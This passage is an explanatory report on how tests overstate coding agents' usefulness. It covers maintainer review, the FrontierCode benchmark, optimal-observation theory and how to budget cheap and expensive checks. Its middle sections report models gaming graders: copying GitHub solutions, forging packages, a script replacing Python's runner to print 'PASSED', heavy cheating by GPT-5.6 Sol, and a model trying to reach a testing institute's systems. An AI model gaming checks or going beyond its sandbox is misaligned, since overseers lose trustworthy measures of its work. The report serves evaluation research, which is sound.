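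The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68 per cent of them. METR used this figure to adjust for the reviewers' strictness, so if maintainers would accept 34 per cent of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50 per cent. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests after this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it.

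Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions, but maintainers also rejected changes that broke other code or didn't solve the original problem, even though the tests had passed.

Human contributors normally respond to comments, but the models had one attempt and couldn't, so METR doesn't treat the difference as a limit on what the models could do. Newer models may also do better. The study measures how much the tests overstated usefulness, not how much a model would improve if developers trained it on maintainers' verdicts instead.

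Asking maintainers to review every output would be too expensive for most training, so some developers try to write down their standards. In Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, the software company Cognition describes a benchmark that asks whether a maintainer would merge a change, meaning accept it into the project. Maintainers write the criteria, and a change scores zero if it fails any that they consider essential. The grader combines several checks:

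- It runs tests on the change, and a model can adapt them to a solution that uses different names or wording.
- It runs the tests that the AI wrote on the original, faulty code, where they should fail.
- It checks that the change doesn't touch unrelated files.
- A model reads the change and applies a written rubric for quality.

In one task, the AI has to send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The user sees the right text, so an ordinary test passes. But if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. This solution fails the maintainer's criteria.

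Each task's creator looks for gaps in the criteria by trying to get a bad solution accepted, then writing a good but unusual one to see whether it fails. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. For example, if a prompt mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in another, the AI should fix both. More than 20 developers each spent over 40 hours per task.

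GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same test results on SWE-Bench Pro V2, at 96.9 and 97.5 per cent, but their scores on FrontierCode 2.0 are much further apart, at 42.8 and 17.7 per cent. The best FrontierCode 2.0 score at launch was 45.5 per cent, for Claude Opus 5.5. The two benchmarks use different tasks and scoring rules, so the drop in scores doesn't directly measure what tests miss.

A maintainer's approval is still a proxy for useful code, and when the goal is speed, reading the code carefully is a poor substitute for timing it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents wrote to make software faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, 18 made it faster, while 9 made no significant difference or made it slower. Of 28 merged fixes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the slow code, so those tests couldn't show that the fix worked.

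### How often models exploit their graders

Models sometimes pass tests with poor code or by cheating deliberately. Measured rates of cheating vary widely because researchers use different tasks and definitions.

One way to identify a hack is to block it and see how the score changes. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 tasks it appeared to have solved. When they blocked access to the site, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. It could evidently have solved about two-thirds of them without copying, but copied solutions earned the same credit. In a later experiment, records showed that Claude Opus 5 contacted code-sharing sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own project in 25.

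Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, identify hacking from results alone. Their 30 tasks range from a small file reader to an entire operating system. The AI sees tests that check each feature separately, while hidden tests combine the features as a real user would. The measure is

gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but a smaller share of the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Comparing the two results doesn't depend on a judge or on what the model writes about its own work. But a gap doesn't show whether the model exploited the visible tests or tried honestly and failed to make the features work together.

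When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR uses more than 100 coding tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR normally counts cheating runs as failures, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). Counting those runs as successes raises the estimate to more than 270 hours (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*).

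In one analysis, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that every model tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests, but it found no clear relationship between cheating and capability. One model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems.

Cheating can also take less effort than honest work. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), which gives agents software tasks lasting many hours, attempted exploits used 5 to 45 per cent as many tokens as honest runs on the same task. On 15 of the 20 tasks the researchers audited, at least one agent tried to cheat, but no exploit earned a reward.

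### Whether better grading reduces cheating

Better graders can stop cheating from raising a model's score, even if models keep trying to cheat. The old SWE-Bench Pro grader ran its tests on the same virtual computer that the agent had just used. In an example of input tampering, Dan and colleagues wrote a script that left the faulty code unfixed and replaced the program that runs Python with one that prints "PASSED". The grader gave the script full marks.

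The new grader copies the agent's changes to a clean computer and runs the tests there. During the task, the agent can't reach anything on the internet except its own model. Some agents then forged software packages they couldn't download. With these forgeries, the tests passed on the agent's computer but failed on the clean one. The new grader would still miss a forgery inside the submitted change, so Dan and colleagues check for those separately.

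The evidence that clearer instructions reduce cheating is weaker. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat, even when they mention it in their reasoning. Dan and colleagues replaced an instruction not to edit tests with a grader that undoes any edits.

Clearer task descriptions help models pass tests legitimately. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the tests required an application's name without the ending ".app", but the description omitted this rule, and no system had solved the task. Once engineers added the rule, all five systems that Dan and colleagues compared solved it. Before a corrected description was published, another engineer wrote a solution from the text alone, and that solution had to pass the hidden tests. A developer who skips this check may reward models for guessing what the tests require, because following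 an incomplete description isn't enough to pass.

### Deciding what to observe

Designers can pay for sensors, inspections or longer tests, but they usually can't observe everything. Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja (2024), in *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?*, ask which observations an agent needs to do its task well. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state.

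In one example, an agent starts on a random square of a three-by-three grid and has to reach the bottom right corner. If it can always tell where it is, it needs 2.25 steps on average. It can do equally well with only two sensors, placed on the two squares directly above the goal, by going down if it detects a sensor and right otherwise. If the designers put the sensors on the middle and right squares of the top row instead, the best possible average is 2.75 steps.

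What a sensor shows can matter more than how many different readings it has. Suppose an agent starts on one of the four outer squares of a five-square corridor and has to reach the middle, and its moves always succeed. A sensor with two readings that show which side of the middle the agent is on lets it take the shortest route, which averages 1.5 steps. If the two readings instead show whether the agent is one or two steps away, it doesn't know which way to go. It then needs an average of 2.25 steps if it can remember what happened after its last move, and 5 if it has no memory and tosses a coin to choose each move.

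Konsta and colleagues define the general problem as follows. Given an environment, a budget of B different observations and a target τ, is there a way to assign observations to states so that

lowest expected cost ≤ τ

with at most B observations? They prove that this problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. The difficulty comes from agents with memory, because even for a fixed set of sensors no algorithm can always determine whether such an agent can reach the target.

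If the agent has no memory and never chooses at random, the problem becomes NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed set of sensors and a strategy, but no known method always finds them quickly. If the agent may choose at random but still has no memory, the problem is in PSPACE, so a computer can solve it with a reasonable amount of memory but may need a very long time.

These results are about what an agent observes when it acts, but designers also choose what to observe when they grade the agent. In both cases, an observation is worth making only if it could change a decision. For example, if two programs differ only in a feature that nobody uses, paying an expert to compare that feature wastes money.

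### Mixing cheap and accurate checks

Suppose a company has £100 to find one useful program. A model can write as many programs as the company wants, and one in ten is useful. An automatic test costs £1, and useful programs always pass it. An expert inspection costs £20 and is always right. The table shows the company's chance of getting a useful program if it inspects programs that pass the test, or picks one that passes when it can't afford inspections.

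| How the company spends £100 | A tenth of useless programs pass | Half pass | All pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tests | 53% | 18% | 10% |
| 5 inspections | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| 40 tests and 3 inspections | 89% | 45% | 27% |

When the test is fairly good, the mixture is much better than either check alone. Out of every 100 programs, 10 useful ones and 9 useless ones pass, so a program that passes has a 53 per cent chance of being useful. The company almost always has at least three such programs to inspect, and the chance that all three are useless is about 0.47³, or 11 per cent.

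The advantage shrinks if training teaches the model to pass the test without writing useful programs. The mixture is only slightly better than inspections alone when half of the useless programs pass, and the £40 spent on tests is wasted when they all do. A developer who sets the mixture at the start of training may therefore need to move money from tests to inspections later, as more useless programs pass.

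Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied a similar trade-off in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They fine-tuned language models on yes-or-no questions about text, with a limited budget for cheap, unreliable labels and expensive, accurate ones. Depending on the conditions, the best choice was to buy only cheap labels, only accurate ones or some of each. Cheap labels can be enough because a trained language model often already encodes the answers, and fine-tuning mainly has to specify the question.

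A more accurate signal can be the worse choice if it is too expensive. Suppose a developer wants to estimate what share of a model's programs are useful. Each check costs c, its result varies randomly with standard deviation σ, and it overstates the share by b on average. With a budget of K, the expected squared error is

b² + cσ²/K

Say an expert inspection costs £50 per program and has no bias, a test costs £1 and has a bias of 10 percentage points, and σ is 0.5 for both. With £500, a developer can buy ten inspections, with a typical error of about 16 points, or 500 tests, with an error of about 10 points. With £5,000, the error falls to 5 points for inspections but stays at about 10 for tests. Inspections become more accurate than tests once the budget exceeds about £1,225.

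A biased test can still show which of two models is better. If it overstates both scores by 10 points, it still ranks the models correctly. But if one model has learned to exploit the test, its score will be inflated more than the other's, and the ranking may be wrong.

Noise can also make a single expert verdict unreliable. The maintainers in METR's study approved only 68 per cent of changes that their projects had previously accepted. If the rejections were random mistakes about good changes, a majority vote of three maintainers would approve about 76 per cent, but would take three times as many reviews. If the maintainers rejected the changes because they share higher standards, more votes wouldn't help.

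### Tasks with almost no gap

A computer can check each step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Each step has to follow from the axioms or from earlier steps, so an invented argument fails. If the goal is to prove a particular formal statement, any proof that passes achieves it, apart from rare bugs in the checker. The look-alike condition for an exact match holds because everything that matters to the goal is in the text that the checker reads. Checking also takes little enough computation to repeat for every attempt during training.

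A maths grader that compares only final answers doesn't match the intended goal in every situation, because a model can guess the right number or reach it by faulty reasoning. Tests usually check a program on a few inputs, whereas a proof can cover all of them.

The formal statement can still differ from what people wanted to prove. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list, with a proof that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the proof is correct. The person also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Together, these two conditions are enough to specify the right output. Such conditions are much harder to write for a program that should be easy to maintain, because ease of maintenance depends on what other people will later want to change.
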